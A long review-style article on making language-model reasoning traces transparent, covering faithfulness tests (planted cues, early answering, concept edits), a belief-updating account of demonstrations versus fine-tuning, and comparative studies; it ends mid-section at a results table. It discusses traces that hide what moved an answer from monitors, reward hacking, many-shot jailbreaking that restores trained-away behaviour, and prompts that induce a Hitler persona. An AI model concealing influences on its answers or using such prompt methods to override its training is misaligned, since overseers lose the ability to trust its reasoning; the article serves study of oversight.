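# In-context demonstrations and fine-tuning as ways to make a language model's reasoning transparent

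## What transparent reasoning is and how it is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. On hard questions, most models do better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace is in ordinary language, and it sometimes, but not always, explains why the model gave its answer. A trace counts as transparent reasoning when it states the factors that influenced the answer, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the answer's real causes. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, because those causes lie in billions of arithmetic operations. They have to estimate it by experiment, and the result depends a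 good deal on which experiment they choose.

Some models write their reasoning trace as part of the reply. Reasoning models write it first, in a separate "thinking" passage that the developer may hide from users. The two kinds of trace are imperfect substitutes for each other. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a study of six reasoning models, found systematic differences between them, and for some models one or two stylistic features were enough to tell the two kinds apart with over 90% accuracy.

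### Demonstrations and fine-tuning

A model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on its prompt, which is the text it receives when someone uses it. Anyone who wants more transparent reasoning traces can try changing either.

People who work on the prompt usually add demonstrations to it. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) represents a demonstration as a triple of question, reasoning and answer. When several triples come before a new question, the model tends to continue in the same manner, which is called in-context learning. The weights stay the same, so the effect lasts only while the demonstrations are in the prompt, and the method works even on a model whose weights the user cannot change.

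Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts and the responses the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of those responses more probable. The same triples can serve as training data. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers, including Ley and colleagues, use low-rank adapters. They freeze a large weight matrix and learn a small correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction requires learning only 65,536 numbers.

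Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the model has no example response to copy. It produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not require the trace to be truthful. The reward may also fail to match what its designers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

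McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, fit all of this into one expression. A model draws its answer *a* and its explanation *e* from

P(*a*, *e* | *x*, *θ*, *p*, *d*, *u*)

where *x* is the question, *θ* the weights, *p* the prompting strategy, *d* the demonstrations and *u* the randomness of sampling. Fine-tuning acts on *θ* and in-context learning on *d*. The answer and the explanation have the same inputs, but they need not depend on them in the same way. A candidate's gender, say, can shift *a* and leave no mark on *e*.

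### Where the question comes from

Interest in using reasoning traces for oversight owes much to a 2022 proposal by Tamera Lanham. She suggested having a model think out loud so that people could inspect and disapprove of its reasoning as well as its output. The proposal has three conditions. Researchers need tests of whether a trace is authentic, so that reasoning they would reject cannot go unnoticed. They need models that pass those tests. They also need a way to oversee authentic reasoning, by screening traces before anyone acts on the output or by training the model to reason acceptably. Lanham noted that such training might push a model to obscure its reasoning.

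Demonstrations and fine-tuning are two possible ways to produce the models that the proposal calls for, but showing that either one works requires tests of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a year after the proposal.

### Readable, used, transparent

Much confusion comes from treating three properties of a trace as one. Suppose a model correctly answers B to a multiple-choice question. When the same question is preceded by a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, the model writes four clear sentences about the subject matter and answers A.

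The four sentences are readable, and a grader can score that from the text alone, without knowing what happened inside the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has its grader score legibility, which is whether a person can follow the trace, separately from coverage, which is whether the trace includes all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. A trace in the wrong language can get zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Neither score measures whether the trace is consistent with the final answer.

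A model's answer may depend on its written reasoning. Researchers can test this by deleting the reasoning. If the answer changes, it depended at least partly on that text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* gives a theoretical reason to expect such dependence on hard problems. The architecture of these models limits what they can compute internally, so a sufficiently complicated computation has to pass through the written text. This argument does not extend to easy questions.

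The trace in the example is still not transparent, because it doesn't mention the professor. The line about the professor led the model to build a case for A, and that case led to the answer, but the reader sees only the case and not the reason the model built it. A trace can also report the reason for an answer accurately without affecting the answer. For example, it might read "the professor says A, so A" when the answer was already certain before the trace began. Lanham and colleagues concede that reasoning can be faithful even if it comes after the conclusion, and unfaithful even if it comes before.

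### The cue test

A cue is a feature planted in the prompt that points to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion, a black square next to an option, or metadata that seems to leak the answer key. The test dates back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and others showed that a model's explanations can omit a bias planted in its prompt. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) run it as follows in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

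1. They take a multiple-choice question and add a cue that points to a wrong answer.
2. They record the model's trace and answer.
3. They move the cue to a different option and ask again.
4. If the model gives the cued answer and then switches to the new one when the cue moves, they count the response as influenced.
5. Another model, acting as judge, reads the trace and decides whether it mentions the cue and uses it as a significant part of the reasoning. A remark at the end that the professor happens to agree does not count.

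A simpler version removes the cue in the third step, but it misses an important case. If the model would have picked the cued option anyway, removing the cue doesn't change its answer, so the experimenter can't tell whether the cue influenced the model.

Two rates come out of this. The cue influence rate is the share of responses in which the cue changed the answer. The verbalisation rate is the share of those influenced responses whose trace says so. Turpin and colleagues combine them:

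effective cue influence rate = (1 − verbalisation rate) × cue influence rate

Multiplying the rate at which a cue changes the answer by the share of those cases in which the trace doesn't mention the cue gives the share of all responses with unreported influence. In one experiment, the untreated model followed the cue in 10% of responses and reported it in 8% of those, which gives 0.92 × 10%, or about 9%. After the model was fine-tuned to report cues and then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded following them, it followed the cue almost every time and reported it 94% of the time, which gives 0.06 × 100%, or about 6%.

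| | Untreated model | After both kinds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cue influence rate | 10% | about 100% |
| Verbalisation rate | 8% | 94% |
| Effective cue influence rate | about 9% | 6% |
| Per 1,000 responses: influenced | 100 | 1,000 |
| Per 1,000 responses: influenced, trace says so | 8 | 940 |
| Per 1,000 responses: influenced, trace silent | 92 | 60 |

The trained model gives far worse answers than the untreated model, because it followed ten times as many cues and every cue pointed to a wrong option. Yet a person reading its traces would miss 60 cases in a thousand, compared with 92 for the untreated model.

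The effective rate should be read alongside the two rates it combines, because a model can also score well by rarely following cues. Turpin and colleagues trained another model to ignore cues. It followed held-out cues (kinds of cue not used in training) in 2.5% of responses and reported only 4% of those cases. Its effective rate was therefore lower than either figure in the table, even though its traces almost never revealed when it had followed a cue. The verbalisation rate also doesn't account for false alarms, so a model that blamed the cue in every trace would score perfectly. False alarms can be detected only in responses that the cue didn't influence, and there are none in the right-hand column, where the cue influences every response.

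The test covers only cues that researchers think to plant, and results for one kind of cue may not hold for another, because models report some cues much more readily than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. A verbalisation rate measured with misleading cues may therefore overstate how often a model reports influences in general.

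Researchers also disagree about what it means when a trace doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace has to leave things out because it compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so a missing hint may show only that the trace is incomplete. They sampled many traces per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, got close to 90% within sixteen attempts, but the two others they tested stayed below 50%, and with metadata or black squares the extra attempts made little difference. The 90% result supports their argument less than it appears to, because if each trace mentioned the hint with a probability of just 13%, sixteen independent attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. Their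 other finding is stronger evidence. Even when the trace never mentions the hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer can pass through the trace, as in the example of the professor. An omission therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning played no part in producing the answer, though somebody monitoring the model still can't see the omitted cause in the trace.

### The early-answering test

Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. If the model would give the same answer without most of its reasoning, the reasoning probably came after the conclusion, and there is less reason to trust it as an explanation. They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each trace, they had the model answer with no reasoning, then with only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on.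 Each time, they checked whether the answer matched the one given after the full trace.

In a toy example from Ley and colleagues, a model is asked for 5! and given only the first reasoning step, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. If it fails to answer 120 from that step alone but succeeds when given all the steps, the steps probably contributed to the answer.

To get a single number, plot the fraction of the trace supplied, *f*, along the bottom and the share of matching answers, *s*(*f*), up the side. The score is the area over the curve:

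AOC = ∫₀¹ (1 − *s*(*f*)) d*f*

In an invented batch of four-sentence traces, the model's answer matches its final answer 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. The area under the line joining these points is 0.65, so the AOC is 0.35. If the model always gave its final answer from the start, the curve would stay at 100% and the AOC would be zero. Lanham and colleagues compute the score for each trace length, then average the scores, weighting each length by how common it is. Ley and colleagues score each trace separately and replace the share of matches with the probability that the model assigns to its final answer.

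AOC scores varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the AOC was 0.44, and the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the AOC was 0.02, and the model got 96% of the questions right with or without a trace. The score did not simply track how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the AOC was the second highest, at 0.26.

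Lanham and colleagues ran three companion tests. In the first, they inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue, which ranked the tasks in nearly the same order as before. In the second, they replaced the trace with rows of dots. This didn't improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that the model benefits only from extra computing time. In the third, they paraphrased the trace. This did little harm to accuracy, which suggests that the model doesn't rely on information hidden in the exact wording.

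Early answering cannot detect what a trace leaves out. It would give the trace in the professor example a good score, because the answer did depend on the argument in that trace, even though the trace never mentions the professor. The test also makes a model look unfaithful if it can answer correctly without a trace, however honestly it shows its working. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, studied the shortest version of the test, which compares a model's answer without a trace to its answer with a full one. Weak models often gave the same answer both times because they favoured a particular letter. After Bentham and colleagues corrected for that bias, the unfaithfulness score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, against 0.025 before the correction). Lanham and colleagues name a further limitation that no variant of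 the test removes, which is that they had no independent access to the model's real reasoning against which to check any of these scores.

### The concept-level test

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, change details already in the question instead of planting cues. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman, each described with a sentence about skills and character. Over 100 trials, the model chose A 26% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose A 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

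To turn this into a measurement they have a second model list the concepts in a question (ages, genders, skills) and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They put each version to the model under test 50 times. Every concept then gets two numbers. Its causal effect, CE, is the distance between the distribution of answers after the change and the distribution before it, averaged over the possible changes:

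CE = average of D(P_changed ‖ P_original), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*y*) log [P(*y*) / Q(*y*)]

D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the gender swap above, using natural logarithms, it is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The second number, the explanation-implied effect (EE), is the share of explanations for the original and changed questions that present the concept as an influence on the answer. For gender it was zero. The faithfulness score for a question is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE over all its concepts. It ranges from 1, where explanations cite concepts with larger effects more often, to −1, where they cite them less often.

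One question from their data describes a rich man and a low-income man who help at a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had by far the largest effect (CE 0.64) and what they were doing had almost none (CE 0.03). Yet every explanation cited what they were doing and none cited their wealth, which gave a score of −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, even though wealth had a sizeable effect (CE 0.28) and only 2% of explanations cited it. Its score was high because the explanations also cited the men's tasks, which did affect its answers. Matton and colleagues insist on reporting results for each concept because explanations can conceal a bias even when the overall correlation is good.

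Correlation also ignores scale, so if a model's explanations mentioned every concept half as often, the score would stay the same even though they omitted much more. The estimates are also fragile because each question has only three or four concepts. Matton and colleagues pool information across questions to make them more stable, but the 90% interval around the −0.34 estimate still runs from −0.92 to 0.28. McMillan and colleagues, who used the same measure on 20 questions per dataset, got 0.169 for GPT-4.1-mini on medical exam questions, with an interval from −0.112 to 0.470. Intervals this wide are too imprecise to distinguish prompts whose scores differ by a few hundredths. The method also depends on the second model, which does not always find the concepts and edit the questions correctly, and it can give wrong results when two concepts tend to vary together.

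### How far the tests agree

These tests often disagree. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed the cue test and replaced each with an ellipsis to see whether the answer depended on it. In many of their settings, the answer depended on more than 20% of these traces, and in one setting on 60%. A trace can fail one test and pass another, as we would expect if the tests measure different properties.

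Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested how well behavioural measures separate traces that people had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model's answer was correct, the measures scored 0.63 to 0.67. When it was wrong, none did detectably better than chance, and 69% of the unfaithful traces belonged to wrong answers. A language model that read and judged the traces did better in both cases, scoring 0.83 for correct answers and 0.68 for wrong ones. Human labels are not a record of the computation either, so the comparison cannot show whether the measures or the labels are wrong. Still, a method may improve one of these behavioural scores while leaving most of the unfaithful traces unchanged, and the score would not reveal this.

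## Theory: how examples in the prompt and changes to the weights compete

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to report what influenced its answers, and someone then prompts it with many demonstrations whose reasoning traces hide such influences. The fine-tuning and the prompt now push the model toward opposite behaviours, and predicting the outcome requires a theory that measures both effects on the same scale. The best-developed candidate treats in-context learning as belief updating, in which the weights set the starting belief and each demonstration adds a little evidence.

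### In-context learning as belief updating

In its initial training, a model learns to continue many kinds of text, such as legal contracts and arguments. The opening of a prompt could belong to several of these kinds, and each further example narrows the possibilities. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They call a pattern of behaviour a concept, and they call the probability that the model follows the pattern its belief in the concept. The term "belief" implies nothing about whether the model holds opinions.

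Take a concept *c*, such as answering questions as a narcissist would, and let *c*′ stand for every other way of answering. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of *c* after a prompt *x*:

log [p(*c* | *x*) / p(*c*′ | *x*)] = log [p(*c*) / p(*c*′)] + log [p(*x* | *c*) / p(*x* | *c*′)]

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 to 88%, and log-odds of −2 to 12%. The first term on the right, which depends on the weights, is the model's starting point before it reads any examples. The second term is the evidence, which is large when the examples are much more probable under *c* than under *c*′.

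If every example fitted *c* and all of them counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, *N*. Earlier measurements had found slower growth, so Bigelow and colleagues let the contribution of the *n*th example shrink as 1/*n*^α. Adding up the contributions gives a total proportional to *N*^(1−α), and the whole formula becomes

log-odds of *c* = *a* · *m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

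The offset *b* is the starting point. The factor γ sets how strongly the examples influence the model, and α sets how quickly the effect of further examples shrinks. The term *a* · *m* describes activation steering, which adds a vector of strength *m* to the model's internal activations while it runs. Without steering, *m* and the whole term are zero.

Converting log-odds to a probability gives an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid. The first few examples barely change a behaviour that starts out improbable, then a few more change it quickly, and after that the curve flattens out near its maximum. The probability passes 50% where the evidence equals the opposing offset, which happens at

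*N** = [−(*a* · *m* + *b*) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were something it would say. Each prompt included between 0 and 128 earlier questions, answered as one of five personas would answer them, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. They fitted the four parameters to the model's average behaviour, then predicted its answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and observed answers correlated at 0.98, and the predicted and observed crossing points at 0.97. The formula did about as well on two other small models and on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which needed fewer examples to adopt a persona.

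These correlations are somewhat less impressive than they look, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted their curves to steering strengths surrounding the omitted ones, and smooth curves are easy to interpolate. In these experiments, the model answered with a single word, so there was no reasoning trace for the examples to influence. Steering also shifts the offset without changing the weights, so the results don't show that fine-tuning works the same way.

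### How many contrary examples it takes

The following numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. A fine-tuned model tends to write transparent reasoning, and every demonstration in the prompt shows a trace that conceals what moved the answer. Set *m* = 0, γ = 1 and α = ½, so that the evidence for concealment is the square root of the number of contrary examples. With an offset of 2 in favour of transparency,

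log-odds of concealment = −2 + √*N*

| Contrary examples | Evidence | Chance of concealment, offset 2 | Chance of concealment, offset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 9 | 3 | 73% | 12% |
| 16 | 4 | 88% | 27% |
| 25 | 5 | 95% | 50% |
| 49 | 7 | 99% | 88% |

Four contrary examples cancel an offset of 2, and 25 cancel an offset of 5, so an offset two and a half times as large takes about six times as many examples to cancel. But the square root of the number of examples grows without limit, so any offset can be canceled if the prompt has room for enough examples.

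The example assumes that fine-tuning changes only the offset, but it might also weaken the pull of each contrary example, lowering γ. Doubling the offset from 2 to 4 moves the crossing point from 4 examples to 16. Leaving the offset at 2 and halving γ also moves it to 16, because half of √16 is 2. An experimenter who tested both models with exactly 16 contrary examples would see concealment half the time in each and conclude that the two kinds of training had the same effect.

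They would differ everywhere else. With no contrary examples, the model with the larger offset conceals 2% of the time and the model with the weaker pull 12%. With 64 examples, the rates are 98% and 88%, respectively. To find out what training did, one has to measure concealment at many numbers of examples and fit the whole curve. It would be better for the developer if training pushed α above 1, because the contributions of successive examples would then add up to a finite total, and no number of them could overcome a large enough offset.

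In many-shot jailbreaking, long runs of examples bring back behaviour that a developer has trained away. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) found that their scaling laws could predict the conditions under which suppressed behaviours returned in this way. This suggests that training had delayed the effect of contrary examples without removing it.

The formula also implies that contrary examples in the prompt can cancel demonstrations meant to make a model transparent. In the derivation by Bigelow and colleagues, the evidence from a mixed prompt depends on the difference between the numbers of examples on each side, discounted for the total number. In the example above, sixteen transparent demonstrations would contribute 4 units of evidence, and sixteen contrary ones would cancel them, leaving only the offset that the weights already had. Someone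 who can add text to the prompt would therefore need only one contrary example for each of the user's demonstrations to leave the outcome to the weights. This is an extrapolation, since in their experiments every example in a prompt pointed the same way. The formula also ignores the order of the examples.

### A change of persona from ten facts

Does fine-tuning belong on the same scale as the prompt? Berczi, Kim and colleagues took up that question in 2026, in a short write-up of work from MATS, a research mentoring programme. They postulate that the contributions simply add:

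log-odds of a persona = prior + shift from fine-tuning + shift from the prompt

Earlier research had shown that a model fine-tuned on harmless facts about a historical figure can adopt that figure's persona and answer unrelated questions in character. Berczi and colleagues tried to get the same effect without training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt containing first-person question-and-answer pairs about Adolf Hitler, on topics such as his birthplace and favourite music. Then they asked the model for its name and family details. In separate conversations, they asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

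With about six facts in the prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. With about ten, it had largely taken on the persona, and its alignment score had fallen from about 92 to 53, although none of the facts concerned politics or ethics. The belief-updating formula fitted the sigmoid curve well. Those alignment scores come from five questions. On a broader set of 38, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also took on the persona but kept an alignment score of 70 to 80 even with 32 facts.

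So a few demonstrations can change much more than they demonstrate. A handful of candid or evasive reasoning traces could make a model's reasoning more or less transparent in general. But three other datasets from the earlier fine-tuning research, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change of persona, even with as many as 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the prompt can only bring out a persona that is coherent and common in the text the model first trained on. It is an open question whether a reasoner who reports every influence on its answer is such a persona.

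In the reverse experiment, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts, then filled the prompt with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five passes. The researchers infer that more training concentrates the prior until the prompt can hardly shift it.

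Each example may have a weaker effect, but a larger offset alone could produce much the same pattern. Before the contrary examples, the model claimed to be Hitler 71% of the time after two passes and 99% of the time after five. If the same prompt subtracted 2 from the log-odds in both cases, the rates would fall to 25% and 93%, a reduction of about two-thirds in one model and 6% in the other. These figures are not directly comparable with the reported recoveries, because they are shares of claimed identity and the recoveries are shares of alignment. Even so, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Fitting one set of curves to fine-tuning and prompting together was listed as future work.

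Other results from the same write-up are harder to explain with a single offset. At the earliest stages of training, the first four to eight contrary examples made the Hitler persona more likely, apparently because their question-and-answer format resembled the training data. In another model, the training data had tied the persona to a special tag. Contrary examples with the tag cut the persona's rate from 60% to zero, while contrary examples without it raised the rate to 72%. Evidence therefore seems to count for or against a behaviour in a particular context, and a model can have different offsets for different contexts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reviews further evidence that fine-tuned behaviours vary in how widely they spread. Some appear well outside the setting in which the model learned them, and prompts that describe a trait during training can make it rarer elsewhere.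 A model fine-tuned to be transparent in one prompt format might therefore have a much smaller offset in another.

### How the two kinds of learning generalise

Even a correct account of how strongly examples influence a model would not explain what the model learns from them. It would not settle, for instance, whether a model that has learned to report a professor's opinion would also report a held-out cue, such as a leaked answer key. General studies of in-context learning and fine-tuning are relevant to this question, but they did not measure faithfulness, and their main results conflict.

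The strongest case for in-context learning comes from testing whether a model can draw inferences from stated facts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material in the prompt and through fine-tuning. One dataset gave the names of fictional celebrities before their descriptions, and the model then had to supply the name from the description. It scored close to the maximum with the whole dataset in the prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because the fine-tuned model had learned its targets so thoroughly that it always preferred names it had seen as completions in training.

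In-context learning had a smaller advantage on another dataset Lampinen and colleagues built, which contained 2,200 short articles about a hierarchy of animals and objects. They replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some relations, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the reversed conclusion. In-context learning still did better on reversals and syllogisms, but it helped very little when the articles contained only one fact about a category.

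Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two methods. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then matched in-context learning and in many cases outperformed it. A developer could similarly use demonstrations to obtain transparent traces and then train on them, though success with nonsense animals is weak evidence that this would work.

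*Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on tasks that contain hidden shortcuts. In the expression 3×(1+2)−(2−2)×(4+1), the second product is zero, and a model that notices this pattern across many problems can skip half the work. The other tasks were code with irrelevant functions, logical formulas with one decisive term, and networks of relations that a short path resolves. Seven models with up to 7 billion parameters were given at most 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned on 1,600. In-context learning did better for every model on code, logic and relations. On relations, Mistral-7B scored 90.9% with in-context learning and 72.5% with fine-tuning. On arithmetic, fine-tuning did better for four of the seven models, sometimes by a wide margin. Yi-6B scored 88.2% with fine-tuning and 48.2% with in-context learning.

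That comparison gave fine-tuning far more data but only one pass through it. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) list it among the studies whose fine-tuning was too weak for a fair comparison. They used artificial languages, each with its own grammar, and gave 18 models the same strings either in the prompt or as training data, with up to 50 passes through the training data. They scored each model on whether it assigned higher probability to a grammatical string than to one with a single error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78.

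When Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar after the learning phase, fine-tuning lost its advantage and did about as well as in-context learning. Both methods coped only with the language closest to the original. This equality may depend on the artificial setting, since fine-tuning generalised better to unfamiliar data when they used ordinary English sentences. In-context learning was also far more sensitive to which symbols made up the strings, and did worst with tokens the models had rarely seen before.

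Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In the celebrity test, a model with the facts in its prompt can read them in either direction, while a fine-tuned model has to retrieve them from its weights, where training may have made them available in only one direction. The grammar test requires the model to infer a rule from many instances rather than look up a fact, and repeated passes over the data help. The shortcut tasks also require inferring a rule, but one pass of fine-tuning may not have been enough to find it.

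Transparent reasoning is more like learning a rule than looking up a fact. The rule is roughly "if something in the prompt influenced the answer, say so", and a held-out cue corresponds to a changed grammar. By analogy, fine-tuning should do better than examples in the prompt on the kinds of cue it trained on, and its advantage should shrink or disappear on others. The analogy is loose because a model also has to detect what influenced its answer, which none of these tasks requires.

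In-context learning and fine-tuning can also reach similar accuracy while favouring different rules. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line separated the classes, and both methods received the same examples in the same order. On Llama3-8B they reached similar accuracy at similar speed. But in-context learning favoured familiar rules, such as which of the two numbers is larger, more than fine-tuning did, even when the correct line ran at another angle.

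Accidental patterns in the prompt could also easily mislead the model. When the labels strictly alternated, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the next label in the alternation. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. A set of transparent demonstrations could contain a similar accidental pattern, for instance if the cue pointed to the correct answer in every other example.

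Fine-tuning collapsed the model's internal activations into two clusters by the middle layers, one for each label, whereas in-context learning preserved much more of the variety in the inputs. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this loss of detail might explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises poorly from few examples. Low-rank adapters reduced the collapse but did not eliminate it. If the same thing happens when a model trains on a few kinds of cue, the model could lose distinctions it needs to recognise other kinds, but the study included no training on reasoning traces.

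### Whether models copy the form of reasoning or the practice

A demonstration of transparent reasoning shows a model how to find what influenced an answer and report it. A model could copy the demonstration's form, including its typical phrases and length, without doing this. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how far models copy only the form of ordinary reasoning demonstrations.

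Models from the Gemma and Llama families received grade-school mathematics problems along with demonstrations from unrelated tasks, such as reasoning about sports or coin flips. The models still did arithmetic, but they picked up the demonstrations' connecting words, such as "so" and "therefore", and used fewer verbs than they did without demonstrations. Some of these off-task prompts raised accuracy almost as much as mathematics demonstrations did. The models could already do the arithmetic, so they apparently needed the examples mostly for their structure.

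Yang and colleagues then corrupted demonstrations of the right task in two ways. They either kept the reasoning and changed the final answer, or kept the answer and made the reasoning wrong, which in the mathematics problems meant swapping plus with minus and multiplication with division. Neither corruption made much difference with four or five examples, but with 40, either one cut accuracy by about half on the mathematics problems and on a set of questions about dates.

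Earlier research had found corrupted demonstrations mostly harmless. None of the alterations in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) significantly affected Flan-PaLM, which had already trained on similar tasks with reasoning traces. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024) reports that randomising the labels in reasoning demonstrations had little effect on subjective tasks, and that the larger models had strong "reasoning priors". These findings are consistent with the halved accuracy. When the offset is large and the examples are few, the model does what it would have done without them, and false content affects it only once there is enough of it.

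The coin-flip task, where the answer is yes or no, gave a different result. False rationales barely affected accuracy however many there were, while false answers led the models to systematically reverse their own answers. The models seem to have learned which answer to give without depending much on the reasoning. If so, a prompt could teach a model to give answers that don't follow from the reasoning in its trace. Confirming this would require checking the traces as well as accuracy, since a model that reversed its answers might also have reversed its reasoning.

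*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding reasoning demonstrations does not always strengthen their effect, although the belief-updating formula might suggest that it would. On classification tasks, performance rose steadily with the number of examples. On mathematical reasoning, with up to 128 demonstrations, the results were unstable for models without a separate thinking passage, and extra examples often made them worse, even for a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved with more demonstrations.

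Llama 3.3 70B is the same model that took on a new persona after ten biographical facts. Those facts only had to bring out a character the model could already play, whereas a worked solution helps only if the model can follow the method and apply it to a new problem. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, choosing demonstrations whose questions resembled the new one helped with classification but not with reasoning, because similar questions can require different methods. Weaker models benefited most from solutions they had written themselves. Order mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew, and arranging 64 demonstrations so that each led smoothly to the next raised accuracy on geometry by up to 5.42 percentage points.

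Demonstrations of transparent reasoning could work in either way. If a model can already tell what influenced its answer but doesn't report it, a few examples might be enough to make it do so. If it can't tell, the examples may teach it only the wording, and it would start to cite the professor's opinion even in traces where that opinion made no difference. The verbalisation rate, which doesn't account for these false reports, would rise in both cases.

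## Studies that compare demonstrations and fine-tuning directly

It isn't clear from theory which of the two methods makes a model's reasoning more transparent, and few researchers have tried both on the same models. The earliest direct comparison appears to be a 2024 study by Ley and colleagues at Harvard University. They tried to raise the early-answering scores of GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using questions from AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat popular falsehoods.

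### The Harvard experiment

The models themselves generated the examples of faithful reasoning. For every training question, the researchers had a model write a trace and an answer, and they scored the trace by early answering. They either generated a single trace with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, set to zero, or sampled ten traces at a higher temperature and kept the one with the best score. They then either drew questions at random or took those whose traces had scored highest. Combining these choices gave four collections of examples, and the researchers also made a version of each with only correct answers, for a total of eight.

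For in-context learning, Ley and colleagues put a few examples from a collection in the prompt before the new question. For fine-tuning, they trained on either all the examples or only a top-scoring percentage. They compared the results with the original model, prompted to reason step by step, and with a model given correct question-and-answer pairs without reasoning. They tested GPT-4 only with in-context learning because errors in OpenAI's API prevented them from evaluating fine-tuned versions.

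The examples were a model's own traces, so neither method exposed it to a kind of reasoning it didn't already produce. The questions contained no planted cues, so none of the examples mentioned one. The experiment therefore tests only whether a model shown or trained on traces that its answers depend on will write more such traces.

The clearest gains came from GPT-3.5 on LogiQA. All the traces in this table come from sampling at temperature zero.

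| GPT-3.5 on LogiQA | Early-answering score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.40 | 47% |
| Demonstrations: bare question-answer pairs | 0.44 | 48% |
| Demonstrations: unselected traces | 0.40 | 48% |
| Demonstrations: most faithful traces | 0.47 | 54% |
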